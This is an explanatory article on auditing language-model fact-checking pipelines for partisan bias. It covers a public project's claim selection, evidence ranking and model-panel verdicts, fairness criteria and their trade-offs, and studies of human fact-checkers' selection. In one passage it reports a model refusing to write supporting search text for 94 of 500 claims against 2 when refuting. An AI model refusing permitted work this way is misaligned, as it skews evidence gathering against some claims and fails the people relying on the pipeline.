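# Auditing Language-Model Systems That Select and Rate Claims in Political Speech

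## How an automated fact-checking pipeline works

Automated fact-checking uses software to find factual claims in speech or writing and judge whether they are true. Journalists have long done this work by hand, but researching and writing an article about one claim takes about a day. Developers now give much of the work to language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and respond to instructions in words. Some fact-checking systems work through whole speeches and debates, and others are bots that answer questions about posts on the social network X. When the speakers belong to rival parties, small design decisions can change how accurate each party appears. Most of the research on this problem comes from the United States.

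An automated fact-checking pipeline is a chain of steps from a transcript or post to a published verdict. In the selection stage, the system selects which statements to check. In the retrieval stage, it searches for documents to give the model as evidence. In the verdict stage, it rates each selected claim. A claim is checkable if evidence could in principle show it to be true or false, and check-worthy if someone has also judged it important enough to check.

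The division into steps goes back to *Fact Checking* (Vlachos and Riedel, 2014), which described four: extract the statements, turn each one into questions, find answers in relevant sources, and reach a verdict from the answers. Later that year, researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington began ClaimBuster, which scored the sentences of the 2016 US presidential debates live for how much they deserved checking. During the 2020 party conventions, Poynter, a journalism institute, reported that Duke University's Squash program had joined ClaimBuster to speech recognition and a database of existing fact-checks, so that a relevant fact-check could appear on screen while a politician was still talking. Squash often matched the wrong fact-check, and in a retrospective for Poynter (2021), the head of the Duke team recalled bizarre matches and many mistakes. Tools of that generation mostly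 spotted claims and looked for verdicts that people had already reached. This was still roughly true when Abels (2022) surveyed the field in *What is the future of automated fact-checking?* By 2026, one language model could do every step. For the GDELT Project's *Legislative Experiments With Gemini*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the factual claims from Donald Trump's whole State of the Union address and checked them by web search.

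Truth-bot, a small public project, is a good running example because it publishes its prompts (the written instructions to each model), its ranking of sources and the votes behind its verdicts. In 2026 it rated State of the Union addresses by five US presidents. It is a beta release that has not been validated. Its scores do not show which president was more honest, but they illustrate the decisions a designer has to make.

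### Choosing the sentences

truth-bot splits the transcript into sentences, and a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labels each one check-worthy, opinion or unimportant. This sorting step, which the project calls triage, runs without the speaker's name, although a phrase like "my administration" gives a good deal away. Each report links to a list of the sentences that dropped out, with the reason for each.

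ClaimBuster used nearly the same three classes. In *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*, Hassan, Arslan and colleagues give "But I think it's time to talk about the future" as an example of a non-factual sentence, "Next Tuesday is Election day" as an unimportant factual one, and "He voted against the first Gulf War" as one worth checking. Their paid participants, mostly students, professors and journalists, labelled over 20,000 sentences from presidential debates between 1960 and 2012. About two thirds of the sentences contained no factual claim, and 24% were worth checking.

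A pipeline's design could first favour one party in how it separates checkable claims from opinion. Vlachos and Riedel left out an assertion that the British Labour government had delivered a collapse in social mobility, reasoning that the term has no universal definition. truth-bot's triage accepted a very similar sentence from Barack Obama's 2014 address, "Upward mobility has stalled", and three models then gave it three different verdicts: misleading, false and true. Causal claims raise the same difficulty. Vlachos and Riedel excluded them, along with predictions, and kept only 106 of 221 statements that professional fact-checkers had rated. truth-bot accepted Obama's claim that the First Lady's Let's Move campaign had helped bring down childhood obesity, and rated it Misleading. A president's party is probably more likely than the opposition to have good news it can credit to its own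 policies. If so, accepting causal claims exposes that party to more bad ratings than treating them as opinion would.

Judging which claims are important enough to check depends partly on the designer's idea of what matters. ClaimBuster learned from its labelled sentences to treat numbers and past-tense verbs as signs of a check-worthy claim; 45% of the check-worthy sentences contained a figure, compared with 6% of the non-factual ones. This probably affects which topics it selects. Social issues made up about 9% of the debate claims that CNN and the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact chose to check in the 2016 primaries, but about 2% of the sentences that ClaimBuster scored highly. A party that campaigns on social issues would get less scrutiny from the software than from the journalists.

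In the same debates, ClaimBuster scored 6.73% of the Democratic candidates' sentences and 5.06% of the Republicans' above 0.5 on its scale from 0 to 1. This is a partisan asymmetry, meaning a measured difference between parties, whatever its cause. It would be partisan bias only if differences in the sentences themselves did not explain it. The scores alone cannot show whether they do, because the Democrats may have made more claims of the kind the software looks for.

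Under truth-bot's rule, speakers get credit for reciting uncontested history. In 1998, Bill Clinton said that for 209 years it had been the president's duty to report on the state of the Union. Truth-bot classified the sentence as check-worthy and rated it True. One of the questions PolitiFact asks when choosing claims is whether a typical person would hear the statement and wonder if it is true, and Clinton's remark would be unlikely to pass that test.

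### Making a claim stand alone

Many sentences are unclear out of context. George W. Bush's "Today, there are 122" is about democracies, which only the sentence before it makes clear. A pipeline can have a model rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. An April 2026 build of truth-bot did this, but some of the rewrites caused problems. They began "Trump claims", so the models that judged them knew the speaker. One rewrite stated that Trump's administration had driven core inflation (price rises without food and energy) to its lowest level in more than five years within 12 months, but didn't specify which of his two terms he meant. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the claim against the term that began in 2017 and rated it false, while Claude Opus 4.7 checked it against figures for 2025 and rated it mostly true.

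The August 2026 reports quote the speaker's own sentence and print its neighbours on either side.

A model may need to know who made a claim to interpret it. Vlachos and Riedel counted the speaker as part of the task because the meaning of a claim that household income is rising depends on whether a British or an American politician makes it. But giving the model the name can also let its associations with that politician or party influence the verdict. truth-bot's later design withholds the name, although the wording of a claim will sometimes reveal it.

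### Gathering the evidence

For each claim, truth-bot runs three separate web searches, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and ordinary code merges the results into an evidence pack of at most ten items. The searches cover only material from the claim's period, so that a 2022 claim is not rated on the basis of a 2026 article. The pack excludes fact-checking sites, so the models have to work from other sources instead of repeating PolitiFact. This also makes any later comparison with PolitiFact's ratings more informative, although the models may still have been trained on those ratings.

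The pipeline orders items in the pack by relevance and uses a ranking of sources when items are equally relevant or conflict. This ranking is the obvious place to look for a partisan effect. Government sites, which the party in power runs, come first, followed by the news agencies AP and Reuters, then established news outlets and academic work, then everything else, with political sources last. In the April build, Claude Opus 4.7 rated Trump's claim of a 56% fall in fentanyl crossing the border as mostly true, largely because his own Department of Homeland Security had announced that figure. The later design sensibly moves government agencies' press releases to the bottom rank, where they can be used to confirm that someone made a claim but never to decide whether it is true. The ranking's examples of news outlets are The New York Times, The Washington Post, the BBC, NPR, CBS, NBC and ABC,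 which leaves it open to the complaint that it omits Fox News and The Wall Street Journal. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* that models left to choose their own sources have a liberal slant too.

It is unclear how much a slanted search affects the verdict. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) tested a pipeline in which a model writes an imaginary fact-checking article about a claim, which then serves as the search text. For each of 500 claims, the model was asked to write a supporting article, a refuting article, and a balanced one. Of all the documents returned by the supporting and refuting searches, only about 42% appeared in both. Yet the share of claims rated "Supported" rose by just 4 percentage points when the search text was favourable, and the other conditions moved every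 verdict category by less than one point. Because these are totals, changes in individual verdicts could have cancelled out, and the model was small, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

The other finding may matter more for politics. The model refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims when asked to write in support of them, compared with 2 when asked to refute them. A pipeline built this way would search less well for evidence supporting the claims that the model's safety training treats as sensitive.

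If the pack contains too little good evidence, truth-bot searches once more and, if it still finds too little, labels the claim Unverifiable without a vote. It gave that label to Obama's 2014 statement that business leaders had declared America the best place to invest, ahead of China. PolitiFact had rated the same sentence Mostly True based on one survey of executives. The threshold is a matter of judgment, and when truth-bot's evidence rules changed in August 2026, verdicts moved in both directions. Obama's claim of more than eight million new jobs went from True to Unverifiable, as did Bush's remark in his 2006 address that the world had about two dozen democracies in 1945. Obama's claim that over half of big manufacturers were thinking of bringing jobs home went from Unverifiable to True.

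### Reaching a verdict

The truth-bot panel has three models. The proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, drafts a verdict from the evidence pack. The critic, xAI's Grok 4.3, judges the same pack independently and is instructed to test whether the claim is actually false. If their verdicts differ, the arbiter, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, decides. The four possible verdicts are True, False, Misleading and Unverifiable, and each decided verdict must cite items from the pack. A fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews close calls between False and Misleading.

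The pipeline uses models from three vendors so that no single company's blind spot decides the rating of a claim. In practice, two vendors decide most ratings because the arbiter votes only when the other two models disagree, and the project concedes that a bias common to all three would go unnoticed. The choice of model for each role also matters. According to truth-bot's *Model panel insights*, the critic voted False more often than the proposer in all five speeches. For Trump's 2026 address, the critic voted False on 48% of claims, compared with 28% for the proposer.

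Under a rule in truth-bot's prompts, a claim that depends on an absolute such as "zero", "never" or "biggest in history" is rated False if the evidence includes material counterexamples, even where the underlying trend is real. PolitiFact, by contrast, allows politicians some "license for hyperbole" when it selects claims. A party whose leading figures talk in superlatives will do worse under the literal reading, but mainly in individual verdicts. truth-bot's summary score counts Misleading and False alike, so the rule changes that score only where a more generous reader would have called the claim true or skipped it as rhetoric.

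Even a claim read literally needs interpretation. On 30 April 2026, two builds of truth-bot gave Grok 4 the same sentence, which claimed that zero illegal aliens had been admitted to the United States in the past nine months. In the first build, Grok answered False and cited thousands of monthly encounters at the border. A few hours later, in the other build, it answered True and cited official reports that the Border Patrol had released nobody into the country. The verdict depended on what "admitted" meant and which documents the search had returned.

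### One number for a speech

Finally, truth-bot calculates a headline score, which is the share of decided claims with true-leaning verdicts. The score excludes claims rated Unverifiable and claims the panel could not settle. Obama's 2014 address scored 93% (69 of 74 decided claims), but would have scored 72% if all 96 claims were counted. Bush's 2006 address scored 86% (32 of 37), but would have scored 67% on all 48. The site colours scores above 75% green and scores from 50% to 75% yellow, so excluding the undecided claims moves both addresses from yellow to green.

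It is reasonable to leave unverifiable claims out of the denominator, because a failed search is not the speaker's fault and counting these claims as anything but true would penalize people for talking about obscure matters. But claims do not drop out at random, and the denominator can shrink by different amounts for different speakers. The panel voted on 70% of the claims in Trump's address and on between 77% and 80% in each of the other four. This gap does not establish a party difference, since there is only one speech per president and Trump's was so recent that some official figures for 2025 did not yet exist.

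A pipeline must also decide how to group labels between true and false. The April version of truth-bot let readers switch between a lenient view, which grouped "Exaggerated" with the true-leaning verdicts, and a strict view, which grouped it with the false-leaning ones. The August version keeps only the strict grouping. On the day in April when Grok contradicted itself, three builds gave Trump's address three different headlines: "Mixed verdict" in the earliest (truth-bot), then "Mostly False", then "Mostly Unverifiable". Each build rated only ten claims, and the later two differed in both the claims they picked and the models they used, so no single decision explains the different headlines.

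### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Researchers use four statistics to score such systems, usually against a reference verdict, meaning the human rating that they treat as correct.

Precision and recall are useful measures for the selection stage. Suppose a speech contains 8 check-worthy sentences, and a program flags 10 sentences, including 6 of those 8. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are check-worthy, 6 of 10, or 60%. Recall is the share of check-worthy sentences that the program flagged, 6 of 8, or 75%. ClaimBuster reached 72% precision and 67% recall on debate sentences. An overall figure can hide a difference between parties. For example, overall recall of 75% could be 90% for one party's claims and 60% for the other's.

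Macro F1 suits verdicts with several possible labels. For each label, F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If eight of ten claims are true and two are false, a system that labels them all "true" is right 80% of the time. Its F1 is 0.89 for "true" (precision 0.8, recall 1) and 0 for "false", so its macro F1 is 0.44. DeVerna and colleagues used macro F1 to score models on PolitiFact's six ratings.

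Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. Suppose two raters each call eight of ten claims true and two false, and they agree on eight of the ten. Their observed agreement is 0.8. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, their expected agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

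The votes that truth-bot publishes for its proposer and critic are enough to calculate kappa for each speech.

| Address | Claims | Claims the panel voted on | Proposer and critic agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1998 | 92 | 71 | 56 (79%) | 0.15 |
| Bush, 2006 | 48 | 38 | 34 (89%) | 0.63 |
| Obama, 2014 | 96 | 77 | 69 (90%) | 0.47 |
| Biden, 2022 | 111 | 87 | 76 (87%) | 0.35 |
| Trump, 2026 | 182 | 127 | 97 (76%) | 0.63 |

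Raw agreement between the two models was lowest for Trump's address, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was the same for his address as for Bush's and about four times Clinton's. Both models called most of Clinton's claims true, so they would have agreed on 75% of them by chance, and they actually agreed on only 79%. They mostly disagreed on the consequential claims. The critic called eight of Clinton's claims false, and the proposer called none false.

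## What even-handed treatment could mean

Critics and defenders of fact-checkers often have different ideas of fairness. Graham (2025) compares totals in *When ‘Fact-Checkers’ Are Weaponized Partisan Public Relations*, counting 1,124 PolitiFact checks of Donald Trump and rejecting the organisation's claim that it chooses its targets without regard to party. PolitiFact defends its procedure against such complaints, replying that it judges each statement separately and that a person or party who makes a series of inaccurate statements will get more checks.

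*The commitments of the Code of Principles* requires members of the International Fact-Checking Network to judge equivalent claims by the same standard of evidence, whoever made them, and not to "unduly concentrate" on one side. Members must also choose claims mainly by reach and importance. If one side makes more of the false claims that reach a large audience, a fact-checker will struggle to follow all three rules.

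Even-handedness about facts also differs from even-handedness about values, and AI companies mostly test their chatbots for the latter. *Clash of Languages* (2026) uses a rubric from Anthropic that compares the quality, refusals and hedging in a model's answers to paired requests, one for a position and one against it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer as one that people on opposing sides approve of equally, and as highly as possible. They studied only disputes about values, such as whether people favour carbon taxes, and not factual questions such as whether the climate is changing. If applied to factual claims, their standard could favour a checker that called a popular falsehood "disputed".

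### Four criteria

Four criteria cover most of what people mean by treating parties alike when rating claims. In the formulas, P(X | Y) is the share of claims with property Y that also have property X.

Under equal selection rates, the pipeline picks the same share of each party's checkable claims:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

Equal shares of adverse verdicts applies the same idea to ratings. Among the claims that the pipeline selected, the same share of each party's should get a bad rating:

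P(rated false | selected, A) = P(rated false | selected, B)

Statisticians call this kind of rule demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to it, using loans as their example. First, even a perfect predictor breaks the rule if the groups differ. For political claims, the relevant difference is in the base rate, the share of a party's checkable claims that are false. Second, careless work can satisfy the rule, since a checker could carefully identify one party's false claims, flag the other party's claims at random, and still pass if the totals matched.

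Equal error rates takes the truth into account. A checker should catch the same share of each party's false claims and wrongly flag the same share of each party's true ones:

P(rated false | false, A) = P(rated false | false, B)

P(rated false | true, A) = P(rated false | true, B)

Hardt and colleagues call this equalized odds. A perfect checker meets it whatever the base rates. But testing for it requires knowing which claims are false, and in politics that usually means trusting a human reference verdict.

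The last criterion is an unchanged output when only the speaker's party changes:

verdict(claim, speaker from A) = verdict(same claim, speaker from B)

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) formally defines a decision about a person as fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership causes changed as well. This last condition works poorly for fact-checking. Party membership probably affects whether a politician repeats a false claim, so on a strict reading a fair checker could not rely on whether the claim was false. Auditors can use a narrower version, the swap test, which keeps the sentence and the evidence fixed and changes only the name or party attached to them.

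A pipeline like truth-bot withholds the speaker's name, so changing the name cannot change the verdict, but the wording of a claim can still act as a proxy for the speaker's party. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to like them. Members of one racial group also like red cars, so they pay more, even though they have no more accidents than anyone else and the insurer never asks about race. Similarly, a model that had learned to associate a phrase with false claims might rate true claims containing it too harshly, and if the phrase were a party's slogan, most of the people affected might belong to that party.

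A checker can also pass a swap test and still make unequal errors. Suppose it catches 90% of false claims about domestic statistics and 50% of false claims about foreign affairs, whoever makes them. If 80% of A's false claims are about statistics and 80% of B's are about foreign affairs, with the rest about the other topic, it catches 82% of A's false claims and 58% of B's. The difference in topics explains this gap, so it isn't partisan bias in the sense used here. A's supporters could still reasonably complain that the tool is better at catching the kind of false claim their side makes most often.

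With more than two parties, an auditor can measure the gap between the best-treated party and the worst-treated one. *Polistemics* (2026) did this for language models that gave information about German and Dutch parties. With good source material, the models' scores for the German parties all fell between 94% and 99%. When the relevant information was missing, the Qwen model scored 28 percentage points lower on Die Linke, a left-wing party, than on the others. A test with good evidence could miss a gap like this, so it would be sensible to test a fact-checking pipeline with thin evidence too.

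### When one party makes more false claims

Suppose parties A and B each make 1,000 checkable claims, and a pipeline checks all of them. A makes 200 false claims (20%) and B makes 300 (30%). The pipeline has the same error rates for both parties, flagging 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. It therefore flags 240 of A's claims (160 false and 80 true), or 24%, and 310 of B's (240 false and 70 true), or 31%.

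Suppose a critic objects to the gap and the developer lowers B's figure to 24%, or 240 flags. If the checker still wrongly flags 70 of B's true claims, only 170 flags fall on B's 300 false ones. It now catches about 57% of B's false claims, compared with 80% of A's. In principle the developer could reach 240 by removing only the 70 wrong flags, but the checker made those flags because it could not tell that the claims were true.

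| | Claims flagged | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 240 (24%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 67% |
| Party B, same error rates as A | 310 (31%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 70 of 700 (10%) | 77% |
| Party B, same share flagged as A | 240 (24%) | 170 of 300 (57%) | 70 of 700 (10%) | 71% |
| Party B, flags as reliable as A's | 360 (36%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 120 of 700 (17%) | 67% |

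Facebook may have made an adjustment of this kind. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022), in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, cite reporting that the company responded to conservative complaints by not labelling some content it would previously have flagged. They argue that this harmed conservative readers, who became more likely to see misinformation. In the example, too, the people most exposed to B's uncaught false claims are probably B's own supporters.

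The last column of the table shows that equal error rates also conflict with equal precision. Precision is the share of "False" labels that are correct, which matters to anyone who sees one. With equal error rates, 67% of the flags on A's claims are correct, compared with 77% of those on B's. To bring B's figure down to 67% while still catching 80% of B's false claims, the checker would have to wrongly flag 120 of B's true claims instead of 70.

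Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the equation behind these numbers. Here the wrong-flag rate is the share of true claims that the checker flags, and the catch rate is its recall for false claims:

wrong-flag rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × catch rate

With a base rate of 0.2, precision of 0.667 and a catch rate of 0.8, party A's false-positive rate is 0.2/0.8 × 0.333/0.667 × 0.8, or 0.10. Party B has the same precision and catch rate but a base rate of 0.3, so its false-positive rate is 0.3/0.7 × 0.333/0.667 × 0.8, or 0.17. If the parties' base rates differ, their precision, catch rate or false-positive rate must differ too.

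Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk label as white defendants who did not. The developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equally reliable labels had to produce unequal error rates of some kind.

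Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, similarly proved that a risk score can mean the same thing in both groups and also have balanced errors only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Even nearly meeting all the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that passing a finite list of such criteria never certifies a system as fair, because if the two groups' data differ at all, the system always fails some other criterion. An auditor can report which criteria a pipeline meets and by how much it misses the others, but should not call it "fair" without saying in which sense.

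### When selection differs

In the second example, the parties are equally accurate. Each makes 1,000 checkable claims, of which 20% are false. The selector picks 10% of each party's true claims (80 from each), but 25% of A's false claims (50) and 50% of B's (100). The verdict stage makes no mistakes, so it rates 50 of A's 130 selected claims false (38%) and 100 of B's 180 (56%).

A reader who compared those percentages would think B much less honest. Both figures are also far above the true 20%, because the selector favors doubtful claims. Yet an audit of the verdict stage alone would find no errors for either party, and a swap test on the verdicts would also find nothing.

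Equal selection rates would not necessarily fix this. Suppose the developer limited B to 130 selected claims, the same as A, and the selector made room by dropping 50 of B's true ones. B would then have 100 false claims out of 130, or 77%, and would look even worse. For a fair comparison, the chance of selection has to be equal given the truth, which is the error-rate criterion applied one stage earlier:

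P(selected | false, A) = P(selected | false, B)

P(selected | true, A) = P(selected | true, B)

To measure these rates, an auditor has to check some of the claims that the selector passed over.

Two standard tests for discrimination give opposite answers in the example. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain both with police searches of drivers. The benchmark test compares how often police search each group. This test suggests that the selector is harder on B, since the selector takes 18% of B's claims and 13% of A's. The outcome test compares how often searches of each group find contraband. If the rate is lower for one group, police are presumably searching that group on weaker suspicion. By that reasoning, the selector is harder on A, because only 38% of the claims it takes from A turn out to be false.

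The outcome test can mislead even when everyone faces the same rule. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, some white drivers have a 75% chance of carrying contraband, some Black drivers have a 50% chance, and all other drivers have a 1% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers, although the threshold is the same for both. Simoiu and colleagues analysed 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that this problem can distort results in practice. For the same reason, readers can infer little about a party or a fact-checking site from the party's percentage of False ratings alone.

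Errors at the two stages also multiply. If the verdict stage in the example correctly rated only 80% of the false claims that reached it, the pipeline would publish a False rating for 20% of A's false claims and 40% of B's. Neumann and colleagues warn that such imbalances can compound from one stage to the next, so measuring each stage separately is not enough.

### Neutral rules and unequal sanctions

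The first example assumed that one party makes more false claims. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Nature, 2024), Mosleh, Yang and colleagues looked for such a difference among real Twitter users. Their paper is the main empirical argument that a neutral rule can penalise one side more.

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarizes a study of 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US presidential election. Half had shared the hashtag #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. It reports that nine months later Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. The researchers had also recorded which news sites the users linked to in the month before the election. They used a list of the 20 mainstream, 20 hyper-partisan and 20 fake news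 sites with the most traffic, and eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was. By those ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group.

Mosleh and colleagues conclude only that unequal suspensions are not in themselves evidence of bias, because the two groups behaved differently. They do not claim that Twitter was neutral, and their data could not show it. To compare error rates, they would have needed to know which accounts had broken which rules. The pro-Trump accounts also had higher estimated chances of being bots, which might explain some of the suspensions.

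A more serious objection is that the people who decide which sites are untrustworthy may lean left. If so, the gap in sharing may reflect their bias, and it can't be used to clear the platform of the same bias. Mosleh and colleagues anticipated this and repeated the analysis with ratings from a politically balanced panel of ordinary people, which Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* puts at 970 Republicans and Democrats. The gap remained, even when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings.

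This is a good answer to the charge that hostile raters produced the result, since Republicans have no obvious reason to mark down sites popular with Trump supporters. It is weaker against other forms of the objection. The panels rated whole sites, and nobody checked the articles that users had shared, even though an untrustworthy site can publish a true story. The panels also did not choose the 60 sites. If the list contained more of the right's bad sites than the left's, even a perfectly fair panel would find a gap, much as a perfect verdict stage does in the second example. Finally, people may distrust a site because they have never heard of it, and the lowest-rated sites included Before It's News and Real News Right Now.

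Two of the same researchers later addressed part of this. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) acknowledge that earlier studies mostly relied on fact-checkers, journalists and academics, and used the quality of a site as a stand-in for the accuracy of a post. They used Community Notes, where X users write corrections to individual posts. X publishes a note only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Of 19,569 helpful notes on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024, about 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. A random sample of posts suggested that Democrats posted more overall.

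The volunteers still choose which posts to write notes on, so selection could account for some of the gap. Renault and colleagues point out that Republicans' share was 60% among proposed notes and rose to 70% among helpful ones. If Democrats had been filing weak complaints against Republicans, the share should have fallen. This outcome test has the weakness that Simoiu and colleagues describe, but it counts against the simplest explanation based on volunteer bias.

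Together, the two studies make it likely that the groups they compared differed in how much misinformation they shared. Mosleh and colleagues found a similar association in seven other datasets, including a survey experiment on false COVID-19 claims in 16 countries, so the result may not be limited to the United States. They caution that people who post about politics differ from the general public and that the pattern could change. Neither study measured statements in speeches or debates, so neither gives an auditor a base rate for them. Even if the difference is real, a particular checker could still be exaggerating it.

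### Choosing a criterion

Which meaning of even-handed treatment to choose depends mostly on what happens after the software flags a claim. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point with three other uses of prediction. Missed cases may matter most in a screening test that leads to a second look, while wrong flags matter most in a decision to detain someone. A doctor who reads a clinical score needs it to mean the same thing for every patient.

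A tool that suggests claims to a human fact-checker resembles the screening test. A bad suggestion wastes a few minutes of the fact-checker's time, while a missed falsehood may never be checked. The tool should therefore catch the same share of each party's false claims. This gives up some control over wasted effort, since the tool might send far more of one party's true claims for checking than of the other's.

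An automatic "False" label with no human review is closer to detention. Neumann and colleagues note that a wrong flag harms the speaker's credibility, whereas a missed falsehood mainly harms the audience and anyone the claim is about. For public labels, publishers should probably prioritize equal wrong-flag rates, even though the labels will then not be equally reliable if base rates differ. In the first example, readers would be right to trust a flag on B's claims more than one on A's, which would be awkward for a publisher to explain.

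Some philosophers, for example in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), reject equal false positive rates (wrong-flag rates) as a measure of fairness. One reason for doubt is that a party whose true claims are often borderline will get more wrong flags even from a checker that treats identical claims identically. An auditor should look at how hard the claims were to judge before blaming the checker.

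The selection stage matters most for a site that publishes scores for whole speeches or parties. Unless true and false claims have the same chance of selection for each party, comparing the parties' scores is misleading, however accurate the verdicts are. The simplest remedy is to check every checkable claim or a random sample of them. The site would then spend money on many dull claims, and its published checks would be less useful to readers who want to know about the important ones.

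Equal selection rates make the most sense in a live debate, where a broadcaster can check only a few statements and wants both candidates' supporters to keep listening. Anyone can verify that the broadcaster followed the rule without deciding which claims are true. But more of the less accurate candidate's false claims go uncorrected. If a broadcaster had 100 checks for each party in the first example and used them all on false claims, it would correct half of A's and only a third of B's.

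Equal shares of adverse verdicts are hard to justify as a target for any of these uses, because a developer can always reach them by ignoring one party's false claims or inventing faults in the other's. A large gap between the parties' shares is still a good reason to investigate.

A reasonable minimum for every pipeline is that its output doesn't change under a swap test. The auditor doesn't need a reference verdict, so the test works even on claims whose facts the parties dispute. But a checker that called every claim false would pass, and so would one that never selected a claim from one of the parties.

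## Whether human fact-checkers select by party

Developers train language models on published fact-checks and score the models' verdicts against them. If journalists choose whom to check based on party, a model could learn the same bias, and its accuracy score would not reveal this because the fact-checks used for scoring would share the bias. Most of the research on whom journalists check concerns PolitiFact, the largest American fact-checker, whose six ratings run from True to Pants on Fire.

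### The critics' counts

NewsBusters, the blog of the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press for liberal bias, counts PolitiFact's ratings of elected and appointed officials. The table shows how many of the checked claims PolitiFact rated Mostly False or worse. The figures come from *PARTISAN TILT* (NewsBusters, 2025), *Zero Lies!* (NewsBusters, 2026) and *Alert The Media! PolitiFact Located a Lying Dem* (Graham, 2026).

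| Period | Republicans, Mostly False or worse | Democrats, Mostly False or worse |
|---|---|---|
| January–October 2025 | 110 of 130 (85%) | 13 of 45 (29%) |
| January–March 2026 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 0 of 11 (0%) |
| May–June 2026 | 15 of 18 (83%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |

For the first half of 2026, Graham gives 71% for Republicans and 31% for Democrats. *PolitiFact TILTS Dramatically Against Trump and Republicans In Its 'Fact Checking'* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Democrats' figure had reached 38% (14 of 37) by the end of August.

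Critics mainly object to how fact-checkers select claims. NewsBusters' *'Nonpartisan'??* (2025) accuses PolitiFact of "aggressive partisan targeting" but adds that the count does not imply any particular rating was wrong. Graham grants that Trump tells "whoppers" but objects to how rarely Democrats get the harshest label, Pants on Fire. By July 2026, Trump had 225 of these ratings, Joe Biden had seven, and Kamala Harris and Bernie Sanders had none.

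Graham also complained in 2025 that PolitiFact checked Trump's description of the New York politician Zohran Mamdani as a "communist", rating it False, but did not check Democrats who called Trump a "fascist". This is better evidence about selection than the totals are, because it compares a claim that PolitiFact checked with a similar one that it didn't. But a critic looking for double standards picked the example, and one pair of claims can't show how common double standards are.

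Trump accounts for much of the difference in the number of checks. He drew 54 of the 130 Republican checks in the 2025 count and 17 of the 32 in early 2026. Without him, Republicans drew 76 checks to Democrats' 45 in 2025, and 15 to 11 in early 2026. The difference in ratings depends less on him. PolitiFact put 79% of the other Republicans' checked claims in 2025 on the false side, compared with 29% of the Democrats'.

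### How PolitiFact says it chooses

Holan (2018), in *PolitiFact is not biased*, writes that PolitiFact looks for bad information to correct, whichever party it comes from, and does not follow "fact-check count formulas". Its audience chief, Ellen Hine, said in 2025 that it tries to choose claims from all sides "without keeping count" (quoted in Graham). She added that it more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make attention-getting or misleading statements.

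The policy on the party in power explains only some of the pattern. In the first nine months of 2024, when Biden was president, NewsBusters counted 107 checks of Republicans and 75 of Democrats, a much smaller gap than in 2025 but still more checks of Republicans. Trump also drew more checks than Biden in the first year of a term, with 54 between 1 January and 22 October 2025 compared with 34 over the same dates in 2021. Trump may have made more statements that PolitiFact considered newsworthy.

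The policy on repeat offenders makes the running totals harder to interpret. A politician with a bad record gets more checks, which can produce more bad ratings and justify still more checks. Even if the original difference in accuracy was real, the totals could exaggerate it.

### Famous members of Congress

Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, avoided one weakness of the critics' counts by including politicians whom PolitiFact never checked. They recorded how many checks each member of Congress received in each year from 2018 to 2021, which gave them 2,170 observations. Their basic model was a linear regression:

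checks per year = a + b × Republican + c × leader + d × news mentions + other controls

Here "Republican" is 1 for a Republican and 0 otherwise, so b is how many more checks a Republican gets when the other factors are equal. "Leader" covers members in senior posts, such as Speaker of the House, and members who ran for president in 2016 or 2020. News mentions are the number of Associated Press articles that name the member. The other controls include time in Congress, Facebook followers and posts, the toxicity of those posts, and the share of links that went to low-quality news sites.

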